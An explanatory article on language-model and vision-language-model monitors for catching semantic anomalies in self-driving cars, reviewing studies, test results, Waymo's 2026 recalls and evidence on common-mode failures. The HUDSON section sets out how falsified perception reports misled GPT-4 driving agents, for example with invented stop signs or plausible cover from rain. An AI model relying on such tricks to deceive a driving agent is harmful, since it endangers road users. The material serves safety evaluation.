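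A confidence score misses these cases because the detector's high confidence is justified. Even a detector that estimated its own uncertainty perfectly could report the stop sign on the billboard with high confidence. A test for unfamiliar objects would miss these cases too, since trucks, billboards and traffic lights are all common.

Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, define the problem formally. If *R*(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ) is the relation between two objects in a scene and *C* is the set of constraints that normal traffic scenes satisfy, the scene is anomalous when

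*R*(*o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ) ∉ *C* for at least one pair of objects.

For the truck, the objects are "traffic light" and "truck" and the relation is "carried on". The hard part is *C*, because roadworks sometimes use temporary lights on trailers, which drivers must obey, so a rule against traffic lights on vehicles would need exceptions. A language model's everyday knowledge could replace a long list of such rules.

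### The Stanford monitor

Elhafsi and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, built a monitor that works as follows:

1. Twice a second, an object detector called OWL-ViT searches the camera image for items on a list of phrases. The team made the list by pairing objects with settings, such as "near the road" or "on the bridge".
2. A program puts the phrases that match into a prompt, which explains the monitor's job and includes a worked example.
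3. A language model considers each object in turn. It answers whether the object is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.
4. The model then classifies the whole scene as normal or anomalous.

The worked example includes a pedestrian with a bright green balloon. The scene is plausible, but the prompt classifies it as an anomaly because the car might mistake the balloon for a green light. Unlike Gilpin's rules, which test plausibility, the monitor treats the description as true and checks it for anything that could mislead the car.

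The team used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model from 2022. Its reasoning errors are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but the errors caused by the descriptions are still relevant.

The tests took place in the CARLA simulator and had five kinds of scenario:

- 10 drives past ordinary stop signs
- 10 drives past ordinary traffic lights
- 16 drives past a billboard or poster showing a stop sign
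- 18 drives near a truck carrying a traffic light
- 15 drives with an airplane, boat, elephant, robot or train in the next lane

The simulated car followed fixed rules, stopping for any stop sign it detected and obeying the colour of any traffic light. Elhafsi and colleagues report that the anomalies made it stop in dangerous places, such as the middle of a junction or a freeway.

They compared the monitor with two older methods. SCOD estimates how uncertain the object detector is about its output. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from those seen on ordinary drives. The team set both to raise false alarms on 5% of observations from the ordinary drives.

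| Monitor | Billboard stop signs caught | Traffic lights on trucks caught | Strange objects caught | All anomalies caught | False alarms, ordinary drives | False alarms, all drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 92% | 32% (printed as 37%) | 22% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 30% | 5% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 48% | 5% | 21% |
| Language model with correct descriptions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 8% |

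The printed 37% doesn't fit the paper's separate figures for stop signs and traffic lights, which give 32%.

A false alarm rate of 22% at two observations a second means a false alarm roughly every 2.3 seconds. The rate was highest for ordinary traffic lights, which triggered false alarms on 46% of observations.

The scoring also inflates the detection rate. The team counted a single alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view as a success, but counted false alarms observation by observation. If an anomaly stayed in view for five seconds, a program that raised alarms at random on 22% of observations would have caught it 92% of the time. The language model evidently did better than chance, because the Mahalanobis method had nearly the same overall false alarm rate under the same scoring and caught only 48%. But the 92% doesn't reflect how soon the alarm came or whether it lasted.

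Most of the errors began with OWL-ViT, which was trained on real photographs and sometimes misinterpreted the simulator's graphics. It often described a real stop sign as an image of a stop sign on a billboard, perhaps because the lighting made the background look flat. When the team supplied correct descriptions, the monitor caught every anomaly and false alarms fell to 8% (last row of the table). In the running example, even those rates would give a precision of only 1.2%.

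### Errors the language model didn't notice

Elhafsi and colleagues also tested whether the monitor could catch ordinary misperceptions, such as a misplaced box or a wrong label. On the ordinary drives, the monitor raised an alarm in 9% of the cases where the car's detector made an error and 42% of the cases where the detector was right. Errors were therefore less likely when the monitor raised an alarm than when it didn't. SCOD caught 80% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 46%.

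The likely reason is that a wrong label usually still produces a plausible phrase, which also limited Gilpin's monitor. The team concludes that the two kinds of monitor complement each other. That seems right, although a car using both at these settings would raise alarms almost constantly.

A second experiment used CLIPort, a neural network that controls a robot arm, in a simulation where the arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls. In 250 trials the table also held an object that looked like a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head, and in another 250 it held an unrelated object. The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the unrelated objects. An autoencoder trained on images of the arm's usual tasks flagged 51% and 24%, respectively.

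These judgements agreed well with human intuition but didn't predict what the arm would do. With a lookalike on the table, the model raised an alarm in 83% of the trials that failed and 90% of those that succeeded. The arm often failed for no obvious reason, for instance by reaching repeatedly for an empty part of the table. It failed about 30% of the time even with no extra object present. A description of the table gives no information about such faults in the controller.

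The team lists several other failures. The monitor once flagged a roadside building because the building might block the car's view, although it had accepted similar buildings elsewhere. It also accepted a stop sign on a billboard because a self-driving car should be able to obey stop signs. Reordering the objects in the description reversed both verdicts. The model's explanations often copied the examples in its prompt, but without examples its answers became less reliable. It also flagged "a house on the sidewalk" because it took the phrase literally, as a house blocking the sidewalk.

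### AESOP and the problem of delay

A car can't always wait for a language model to finish reasoning. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called AESOP that divides the work between a fast test and a slow one.

The fast test uses an embedding model, which turns a description into a list of numbers so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. AESOP stores the embeddings *e*₁, *e*₂, … of descriptions from normal operation. The simplest score for a new description with embedding *e* is

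*s* = −maxᵢ (*e*ᵢ · *e*) / (‖*e*ᵢ‖ ‖*e*‖),

which is high when even the most similar stored scene is not very similar. The main tests used the five closest scenes instead of one. AESOP raises an alarm if the score is above the 95th percentile for normal scenes.

An unfamiliar scene may be harmless, so the alarm only starts the slow test. A larger language model reads the description and decides whether the vehicle should carry on or switch to a fallback, such as landing in a field. Meanwhile, the vehicle must stay within reach of the fallbacks. The planner therefore computes a path to each available fallback and makes all the paths share their first *K* time steps, where *K* is the longest the model may take to answer. The vehicle follows the shared part while it waits, which usually means slowing down. Sinha and colleagues prove that if the answer arrives in time, the vehicle will reach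 the fallback the model chose.

In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP reached the chosen landing area every time. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that began planning a fallback only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. The perfect score follows from the design, because the simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. When the team timed real queries over the internet, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. The simulated drone planned only 4 seconds ahead, so waiting for GPT-4 would have required a very different plan. Long delays are still a problem in newer work, such as *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026), whose video monitor had a median delay of 46.9 seconds.

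The proof also doesn't cover whether the model chooses well. In written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones.

The team also flew a real drone, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the slow reasoner. The drone's task was to land on a red box. When another drone was already there, it went to a blue box instead, and when both boxes had drones on them, it hovered in a holding area. In another flight, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast test, and the language model correctly had the drone land as planned. These flights demonstrated only a few scenarios, so they don't provide an error rate.

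With MPNet, a small embedding model, the fast test could run 18.8 times a second on a computer small enough for a drone. On the Stanford driving scenes, MPNet caught 69% of anomalies with a false alarm rate of 5%. Mistral, a larger model, caught 95% at the same false alarm rate but took about a third of a second per description.

Using two stages could still greatly reduce false alarms. If Mistral and GPT-4 did as well together as in these separate tests, the system would catch about 85% of dangerous anomalies and intervene needlessly in 0.5% of normal scenes. In the running example, precision would be about 14%. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes the two models make independent errors, although both use the same description. If the fast test misses an anomaly, the slow model never checks it.

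### Reasoning about falsified reports

The Stanford tests used strange scenes that nobody had tampered with. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on descriptions that an attacker had falsified. The models acted as driving agents, choosing manoeuvres rather than only raising alarms.

Across 66 scenarios, the attacks on four earlier agents caused a crash or a traffic violation 63% of the time on average. In one scenario, a stop sign's label changed to a speed limit of 100 km/h. One agent kept its speed because it had retrieved a record of a similar, ordinary drive in which that was the right decision. Another noticed the change but still didn't brake.

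Song and colleagues then built HUDSON, which takes the labels, positions and speeds of objects from the driving software over several frames. It adds the weather, the time and the type of road, writes everything out as text, and instructs the language model to look for three kinds of inconsistency. The paper gives a case of each:

- In the temporal case, a stop sign became a speed-limit sign as the car approached. GPT-4 judged that the first label was probably right and prepared to stop.
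- In the spatial case, the vehicle ahead appeared to jump into another lane. GPT-4 found the movement too sudden and changed lanes to avoid a collision.
- In the contextual case, the label of the vehicle ahead changed to "stop sign". GPT-4 reasoned that traffic signs don't move and kept its speed.

The team ran 3,300 simulated tests with GPT-4. It noticed an inconsistency in 83% of them and made a safe decision in 86%, but the results varied widely between attacks:

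| Attack | Inconsistency noticed | Safe decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label on a sign or vehicle | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden vehicle, stop sign or pedestrian | 100% | 100% |
| Invented vehicle | 97% | 100% |
| Invented stop sign | 90% | 13% |
| Invented pedestrian | 72% | 77% |
| Vehicle shifted into the car's path | 97% | 100% |
| Pedestrian shifted into the car's path | 25% | 73% |
| Vehicle shifted out of the car's path | 48% | 45% |
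| Pedestrian shifted out of the car's path | 59% | 93% |

HUDSON scored perfectly on hidden objects, where the context checks that worked from a single picture were weakest. It had the earlier frames, so when a vehicle disappeared from the description, GPT-4 assumed that it was still on the road.

When an attack invented a stop sign, GPT-4 usually doubted the sign but stopped anyway. Stopping is defensible for a driver who can't rule out a real sign, but it is also what the attacker wanted. GPT-4's worst result for safety was probably on attacks that made a vehicle in the car's path appear to be outside it. The car may then hit that vehicle, and GPT-4 made a safe decision less than half the time.

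The descriptions sometimes included details that could innocently explain the effects of an attack. When a false pedestrian appeared suddenly on a rainy street, GPT-4 attributed the sudden appearance to poor visibility and judged the scene realistic. Gilpin's rules similarly accepted a moving mailbox in a hurricane.

Every test began with four correct frames, followed by three falsified ones. A sticker, however, is already on the stop sign when the car arrives, so there might be no earlier correct label for the false one to contradict. GPT-4 also made fewer safe decisions when it had fewer correct frames. The tests altered the reports directly and didn't include an attacker who knew HUDSON's instructions and tried to avoid inconsistencies, so the perfect scores apply only to abrupt changes.

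Without the instructions, GPT-4 made safe decisions in only 14.5% of 330 tests and didn't call any scene inconsistent. It was evidently able to question the reports but treated them as true unless the prompt instructed it to doubt them. With the instructions, it also called 7 of 100 normal scenes inconsistent. Five of those were roads with no other objects nearby, and the other two contained a real fault, because the simulator had changed a vehicle's identification number.

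GPT-4 took 11.8 seconds to respond on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 164 metres. Two smaller models, Llama 3 and Gemma, took 3.2 and 2.4 seconds but made safe decisions in only 74% and 80% of attacks.

### Twelve failures from real roads

All the driving results above come from simulators. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) used images of 12 real situations that had caused problems for automated vehicles. The situations included a truck carrying traffic lights, a car with a picture of cyclists on its back, lines of road salt that resembled lane markings, and a police officer directing traffic. OWL-ViT described each image, and four language models classified the descriptions and gave a confidence level.

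The published table marks every case as an anomaly for every model, with confidences from 5% to 95%. For the truck carrying traffic lights, the four confidences were 85%, 60%, 18% and 85%. For the police officer, they were 85%, 5%, 82% and 10%. It isn't clear what an anomaly verdict with 5% confidence means, or whether a car should act on it.

The table contains no ordinary scenes, so a program that always answered "anomaly" would have done just as well. Loukas and colleagues had also put a phrase for each problem on OWL-ViT's list beforehand, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". The detector still had to match the phrase to the image, but a person had already worked out what was unusual about the scene. On the road, some dangerous cases would not be on the list.

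### What the description leaves out

Some of those phrases omit what caused the failure. In one of the 12 cases, a car mistook waving flags with bold red and yellow areas for changing traffic lights. The phrase on the list was "a vertical white promotional flag banner", which doesn't mention the red or yellow. In another, heavy water spray hid a pedestrian dummy. The phrase described workers spraying water across a road and didn't mention anyone behind the spray. The four models gave that scene confidences of 70% to 92%, which might have made a car more cautious, but they could not have inferred the dummy from the phrase.

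A language model that receives only text can check whether the reported objects make sense together, but not whether the description omits something important. If the detector writes "a traffic light" instead of "a truck carrying a traffic light", the language model can't detect the anomaly. The opposite mistake may be more dangerous. When OWL-ViT described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard, a language model could have reasoned correctly from that description and still concluded that the car should ignore the sign.

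In AESOP's tests on the Stanford scenes, the Mistral version of the fast test was 70% accurate with OWL-ViT's own descriptions and 94% accurate with corrected ones. A better detector would presumably recover part of that difference, but probably not all of it, because the correction also added any anomaly that OWL-ViT had missed, and the anomalies were what the checker was supposed to find.

More detail in the description doesn't always help. The accuracy of MPNet, AESOP's small embedding model, tended to fall as the number of objects in a scene increased. The Stanford monitor's sensitivity to word order suggests a similar problem, though stronger models may handle long descriptions much better.

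Omitting details from the description also has advantages. When Sinha and colleagues tested the fast detector on routes absent from its stored scenes, the false alarm rate rose to 19% with Mistral, while a version that used the images directly reached 57%. The images contained many new but harmless details, such as unfamiliar buildings, that the text left out. Song and colleagues chose text to limit what an attacker can do. An attacker who falsifies a label or a speed can still mislead the language model, but can't easily insert new instructions into a description with a fixed format, whereas an altered image might influence a model that takes images as input.

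HUDSON's descriptions would still help little with the two Tesla failures, because they list labels, positions and speeds but not whether a sign is part of an advertisement. The speed of the traffic lights on the truck might reveal that something was wrong, since they were moving at 80 mph and real traffic lights are fixed in place. But a stop sign printed on a billboard is stationary, like a real one, and a plausible position beside the road would give the language model little reason to reject it. Elhafsi and colleagues and Brusnicki and colleagues both recommend giving the model the image as well, so that it can see the rest of the billboard.

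## Vision-language models that watch the road

Vision-language models take images as well as text. In March 2026, a group based mainly at New York University proposed running one alongside a car's ordinary driving software. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, call it a semantic observer, and it works as follows:

1. The observer takes five frames covering the last five seconds from the front camera.
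2. A prompt asks the model whether the scene violates normal driving expectations. For example, nothing unexpected should be in the road, signs should stay still, and other road users should follow the traffic rules.
3. The model answers "Normal" or "Anomaly".
4. If it is confident that there is an anomaly, the observer hands control to a separate fail-safe system.

The observer would repeat this once or twice a second, and the main software wouldn't wait for it. Runwal and colleagues consider this fast enough because semantic anomalies develop over seconds.

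### From 25 seconds to half a second

The group used Cosmos-Reason1, a 7-billion-parameter model from the chipmaker Nvidia. On a fast graphics card, the unoptimised model needed about 25 seconds per frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 350 metres. The optimised version took about half a second, in which the car travels about 7 metres.

The paper credits FlashAttention2, a program that does the same calculations with fewer slow transfers to and from memory, and quantization, which compresses the model by storing each parameter less precisely. The group used the NVFP4 format, which takes 4 bits per number instead of 16.

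The paper's other timings suggest that compression contributed little to the speedup, most of which probably came from FlashAttention2 and from limiting the model to very short answers. With FlashAttention2 and the full 16 bits, a check on five frames took 0.485 seconds. A different 4-bit format, NF4, reduced that only to 0.436 seconds, and an 8-bit format raised it to 0.787 seconds because converting the numbers took longer than the simpler arithmetic saved. Compression still saves memory, which is scarce in a car, but it can make the model less accurate, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for NVFP4.

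### Damaged roads and different cameras

The group first tested accuracy on 2,162 still images, 1,715 of damaged roads and 447 of undamaged ones. This was not really a test of semantic anomalies, because a pothole isn't a familiar thing in a misleading combination. The best setup, which used NF4 and a detailed prompt, had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.47.

That precision is less impressive than it sounds, because 79% of the images showed damage and a program that always raised an alarm would have had a precision of 0.79. The observer also flagged 168 of the 447 undamaged roads, a false alarm rate of 38%. In the running example of 100 wrong reports in 100,000, these rates would produce 47 correct alarms and about 37,500 false ones. An alarm would raise the chance that the report was wrong from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 800.

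The prompt's wording made a large difference. With a shorter prompt, the same compressed model flagged only about 100 images, but all except two were damaged. Its recall fell to 5.7% and its false alarm rate to about 0.4%, so each alarm was much stronger evidence of damage. With the shortest prompt, the model produced no usable answers.

Runwal and colleagues also tested FCDD, a network that learns what normal images look like and highlights unusual areas. It separated damaged from undamaged roads almost perfectly, with an AUC of nearly 1.0. But all the undamaged roads came from one collection, Cityscapes, and all the damaged ones from another, RDD2022, which used different cameras in different places. FCDD had trained on over 31,000 images from the same two collections, so it could tell the collections apart by features such as colour or camera angle, without learning to recognise a pothole.

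Runwal and colleagues attribute the score to this difference. A fair test would need damaged and undamaged roads filmed with the same cameras. Cosmos-Reason1 had no special training on the two collections, so it had less chance to learn the shortcut, and its lower score doesn't show that it was worse at judging roads.

### The collapse on video

The second test, which was closer to driving, used 224 clips from a British website where learner drivers practise spotting hazards. The paper reports counts for 246 decisions, 66 of them about hazards, and the false alarm rates below come from those counts.

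| Format | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision | Accuracy | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 77.3% | 46.7% | 37.8% | 59.8% | 0.485 s |
| 8-bit | 75.8% | 45.0% | 38.2% | 60.6% | 0.787 s |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 10.6% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 68.7% | 0.436 s |

With NF4, the observer missed 59 of the 66 hazards. It flagged hazardous and normal scenes at nearly the same rate, so its alarms did little to distinguish the two. It still had the highest accuracy of the three because most scenes were normal; always answering "Normal" would have scored 73%.

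NF4 had been the best format on still images, so an engineer who tested only those would have chosen the worst one for video. Runwal and colleagues conclude that nobody should use it in a video observer. It is less clear that video caused the collapse. The video test limited the model's answers to three tokens (words or parts of words), which may have contributed, because the group had already found that NF4 needed a detailed prompt and structured reasoning to work well on still images.

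The 16-bit version has a different weakness, a false alarm rate of 47%. At one or two checks a second, that means a false alarm every one or two seconds. The group suggests waiting for several alarms in a row before handing over control. But consecutive five-second windows share most of their video, so the model would tend to repeat its mistakes, which would limit the benefit of waiting.

Runwal and colleagues set targets of at least 80% precision, at least 90% recall and at most one second per check. They report that the observer meets the precision target and falls 13 percentage points short on recall, but the precision figure comes from still images and the recall figure from video. On video, precision was less than half the target, and none of the setups came close to meeting both targets. They say the observer must not be the only safety layer until its recall improves, and they have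 not yet tested it in a vehicle.

### A second opinion on signs, lanes and vehicles

Vision-language models do better on narrower questions they were trained to answer. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, trained six models on three perception tasks: naming a traffic sign, choosing a steering direction (left, right or straight on), and finding a car in the picture. The sign images were real photographs, and the images for the other two tasks came from the CARLA simulator.

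Before training, the best model named only 31% of the signs correctly and chose the right steering direction 51% of the time. After training on all three tasks together, the six models named between 90% and 99% of the signs correctly.

The team then tested the models on three known attacks: shadows cast on signs, a patch on the road that looks like dirt, and a camouflage pattern on vehicles. The table compares the models' loss of accuracy with that of ordinary networks trained on the same data. The last column averages the paper's results for the six models.

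| Task | Attack | Points lost by ordinary networks | Average points lost by vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming signs | Shadow | 39 and 73 (two networks) | 11.9 |
| Choosing a direction | Road patch | 40 | 8.0 |
| Finding a car | Camouflage | 35 | 5.5 |

The paper's summary gives an average accuracy loss of under 8%, but its detailed results average about 8.5 points. Either way, the vision-language models lost far less accuracy than the ordinary networks. The strongest model, NVILA-8B, lost less than 0.3 points on two of the tasks but 8 to 13 points on signs.

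The usual defence, adversarial training, adds attacked images to a network's training data. It raised one ordinary network's accuracy on shadowed signs from 23% to 60%, but reduced its accuracy on normal signs from 96% to 68%. The vision-language models could handle shadowed signs without that loss of accuracy on normal ones.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues suggest running a vision-language model in parallel with the ordinary perception system and giving the planner both outputs. The system could simply raise an alarm whenever the two disagree about a sign. The paper doesn't test this, but its figures set limits on how well it would work. NVILA-8B misread about 1% of normal signs, so it would trigger false alarms on at most about 1% of the ordinary network's correct labels. On shadowed signs, it was right 86% of the time and the weaker ordinary network 23% of the time, so it must have disagreed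 with at least 82% of that network's wrong labels. In the running example, if all the wrong reports came from this attack, precision would be about 8%, which is still low but much better than the semantic observer's.

These figures apply only to attacks designed for other networks. The team calls the attacks "unseen" because the models had not trained on attacked images, but the paper reports no attack optimised against a vision-language model. It is useful to know that existing attacks transfer poorly to the new models, but this is far from showing that the models are hard to attack. The context-profile checker also did well until its designers attacked it directly. A model that can read may be open to a new kind of attack that uses misleading text in the scene.

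Speed is less of an obstacle here. NVILA-8B took 80 milliseconds per image on a server graphics card, within the 100 milliseconds that the paper gives as a typical target for perception. LLaVA-7B, an older model of similar size, took 851 milliseconds. Compressing LLaVA-7B slowed it to 2.2 seconds at 8 bits and 11.7 seconds at 4 bits. The semantic observer also became slower with 8-bit compression.

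### What went wrong in Waymo's 2026 recalls

A second opinion on a label can't help when the label is right but the car responds badly. Waymo's recalls in 2026 included both wrong labels and bad responses to correct ones. Each recall covered thousands of robotaxis. Because Waymo owns them all, it carried out the recalls by updating the software or restricting where the cars could drive.

| Date | What happened | Kind of failure |
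|---|---|---|
| April 20 | A car detected flood water, slowed down and drove on | Wrong response |
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars in Phoenix passed ramp-closure signs and entered roadworks | Misperception |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | One or both |
| October 1 to November 9 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes in 11 incidents | Unclear |

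The flood is the clearest case of a wrong response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed in May, describes an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but didn't stop. A plausibility check would have accepted the detection, because it was correct. The car may still have misjudged the depth, which the recall report doesn't discuss, but Waymo defines the defect as slowing without stopping. Its interim remedy was to keep cars away from roads at risk of flooding through weather restrictions and map changes.

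The Phoenix incidents were misperceptions, since the cars did not recognise the closure signs, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A checker that tests only reported objects would have had no signs to test, but one that examined the camera images might have noticed them. Because the roadworks were planned, a map of planned closures could also have revealed the error. Waymo's remedy included better ways to identify such zones before a car reached them.

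The Bay Area incidents are harder to classify, because Waymo attributes them to giving too much priority to other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". A car that recognised the cones but drove between them to avoid something else would have made no perception error. Waymo's software update tried to fix both problems. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, which is sensible when the evidence is too weak to justify stopping.

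All the affected cars had the update by June 29, but cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles. The eleven incidents don't show whether the update reduced the problem, because that depends on how far the cars drove on freeways before and after it. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's motor vehicle regulator banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. Waymo then stopped its freeway trips nationwide.

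Waymo's public explanation doesn't establish whether the autumn failures began with perception. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) quotes only a general statement that, in unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. Waymo was still working on a remedy.

In a separate incident in November, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The car may well have identified every vehicle correctly, but responding properly also required inferring why the police were driving that way.

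Waymo filed another recall on the same day as the one over closed lanes, this time after a collision. The car had obeyed a police officer directing traffic, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. This seems to be a failure of memory more than of recognition. A monitor could assume that the officer was still there, as GPT-4 did with hidden vehicles in the HUDSON tests.

A fix for a specific situation may also fail. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, from December 2025, lists 12 citations for Waymo cars for their behaviour around stopped school buses. Waymo had updated the software in November 2025. A year later, according to Claims Journal, regulators opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it.

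### Predicting the right action first

To catch the error in the flood, a monitor would have had to judge the car's action as well as the scene. In November 2026, Adejumo and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the semantic observer, described a monitor that does this in two stages:

1. A vision-language model watches 2.5 seconds of video that ends before the car's decisive response. It predicts whether the scene requires the car to continue, slow, stop or wait.
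2. A program summarises the car's actual motion in a sentence, such as that it slowed from 45 mph to a stop. The model then compares this with its prediction.

The first stage hides the outcome so that the model can't simply approve of whatever the car did. If the predicted action is *e* and the observed motion is *c*, the monitor raises an alarm when *c* is not in *M*(*e*), the set of acceptable motions:

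*M*(continue) = *M*(slow) = {continued, slowed}

*M*(stop) = {stopped, waited}

*M*(wait) = {waited}.

One test clip shows a stop sign on a billboard above a highway. The model reasoned that a car doesn't have to obey a picture of a sign and predicted "continue". The car stopped, which isn't an acceptable motion for "continue", so the monitor raised an alarm. A monitor that judged only the scene might have flagged the billboard even if the car had correctly driven past it.

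In the Waymo flood, the monitor would have raised an alarm if it had predicted "stop", because the car only slowed. If it had predicted "slow", it would have made the same mistake as the car and raised no alarm. The rule also treats continuing and slowing as interchangeable, so the monitor misses needless slowing even when its prediction is right, and it would have raised no alarm when the Tesla slowed for a projected pedestrian.

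The team compared this monitor with a one-stage version that judged the action directly from the video. The test used 235 clips, 110 with an inappropriate action and 125 with an appropriate one. Specificity is the share of appropriate actions that the monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Inappropriate actions caught | Recall | Appropriate actions accepted | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 59 of 110 | 0.536 | 116 of 125 | 0.928 |
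| Two stages | 85 of 110 | 0.773 | 110 of 125 | 0.880 |

The two-stage monitor caught 26 more inappropriate actions and raised 6 more false alarms. On a road, where nearly all actions are appropriate, the extra false alarms would far outnumber the extra catches. If 100 of 100,000 actions were inappropriate, the monitor would catch about 24 more of them and raise about 4,800 more false alarms, or roughly 200 for each extra catch.

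Raising more alarms explains only part of the two-stage monitor's higher recall. If the one-stage version had added alarms at random until it reached the same false alarm rate, its recall would have risen only to about 0.56. But the gain can't be credited to the hidden outcome alone, because only the two-stage monitor received the car's motion as text and the rule for comparing it with the prediction.

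In a variant of the test where a person marked the moment of decision in each clip, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as stopping for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard that looked unusual. Waymo's flood and construction-zone failures were of the second kind, which is usually more dangerous.

Almost all the difficulty was in predicting what the scene required. When the prediction was acceptable, the comparison was right in 180 of 181 cases. Adejumo and colleagues tried eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 72 clips. Qwen3.8-27B, the general-purpose model they chose, predicted exactly the right action in 31 clips, while the smaller of two models specialised for driving did so in 18. They didn't test the strongest closed models, which might well do better.

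### The limits of generated video

The team generated every test clip with Nvidia's Cosmos 3, a video-generation model, because unsafe reactions to unusual scenes are rare and staging them would be dangerous. They wrote 112 pairs of scenarios, each describing an appropriate and an inappropriate response to the same scene. In one pair, a car at a fire either stops before a charged hose lying across the road or drives over it. Of the pairs, 42 were derived from documented incidents, including the Waymo flood.

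Cosmos 3 generated each clip separately, so two videos may look different even when their descriptions of the scene are the same. The inappropriate actions may therefore come with other visual differences that a monitor could learn to use. A stronger test would keep the video of the scene and swap only the car's motion. The team also estimated the motion data, using a version of the model that had generated the clips. Reviewers regenerated or excluded clips in which the motion didn't match the intended action, which probably made the test easier than one based on ordinary driving footage.

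The 235 clips show only 15 kinds of scenario, with changes of weather, lighting and setting. The monitor's accuracy was 94% when the team trained the first stage on some clips and tested it on others from the same scenarios. On new scenarios it fell to about 73%, lower than without the extra training. One scenario, involving a mural, accounted for half the errors in the variant with marked decision times. The team also chose an instruction about pictures of hazards after trying more than 30 wordings on the same clips, so the results may somewhat overstate how well both monitors perform.

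The monitor checks an action after the car has taken it, and it is too slow to intervene anyway. Adejumo and colleagues mention checking the planned path instead but haven't tested that.

A slow monitor could still be useful for reviewing recorded drives. In Phoenix, one Waymo drove past closure signs on April 11, eight days before five others did the same, and Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the incidents on April 20. A monitor that flagged the first one overnight would have given engineers a week to act. However, it would have had to catch a type of failure it missed more than half the time in testing, and engineers would have had to find that alarm among the false ones. The monitor wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary clips in the test, and at that rate a fleet of almost 4,000 cars would produce far too many false alarms to review by hand.

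## Whether the checker and the perception system fail together

Researchers tested most of the checkers described so far on errors they created themselves, such as altered labels and patches of noise. Such tests can't show whether a checker tends to fail on the same scenes as the perception system. If it does, it will catch fewer errors on the road than its general accuracy suggests. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when two components fail at once for the same reason. The best-known evidence of such failures comes from ordinary software.

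### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write programs to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions on the same input and uses the majority output. With only two versions, a disagreement can serve as an alarm. The Airbus A310, for example, had two programs controlling the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Estimates of how much this method improves reliability usually assumed that the versions would fail independently.

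John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote an anti-missile program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Each program produced 241 results per input, and a single wrong result counted as a failure.

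Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

In one pair, a program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them too. The Irvine program was right on 99.9% of all inputs, but as a checker it would have been wrong every time the Virginia program failed. Comparing their outputs could have revealed these failures only where the two wrong outputs differed.

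Some of the shared mistakes were natural. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

### The dispute over the result

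Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He and several former students argued that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA study of six programs, they had found very few identical faults.

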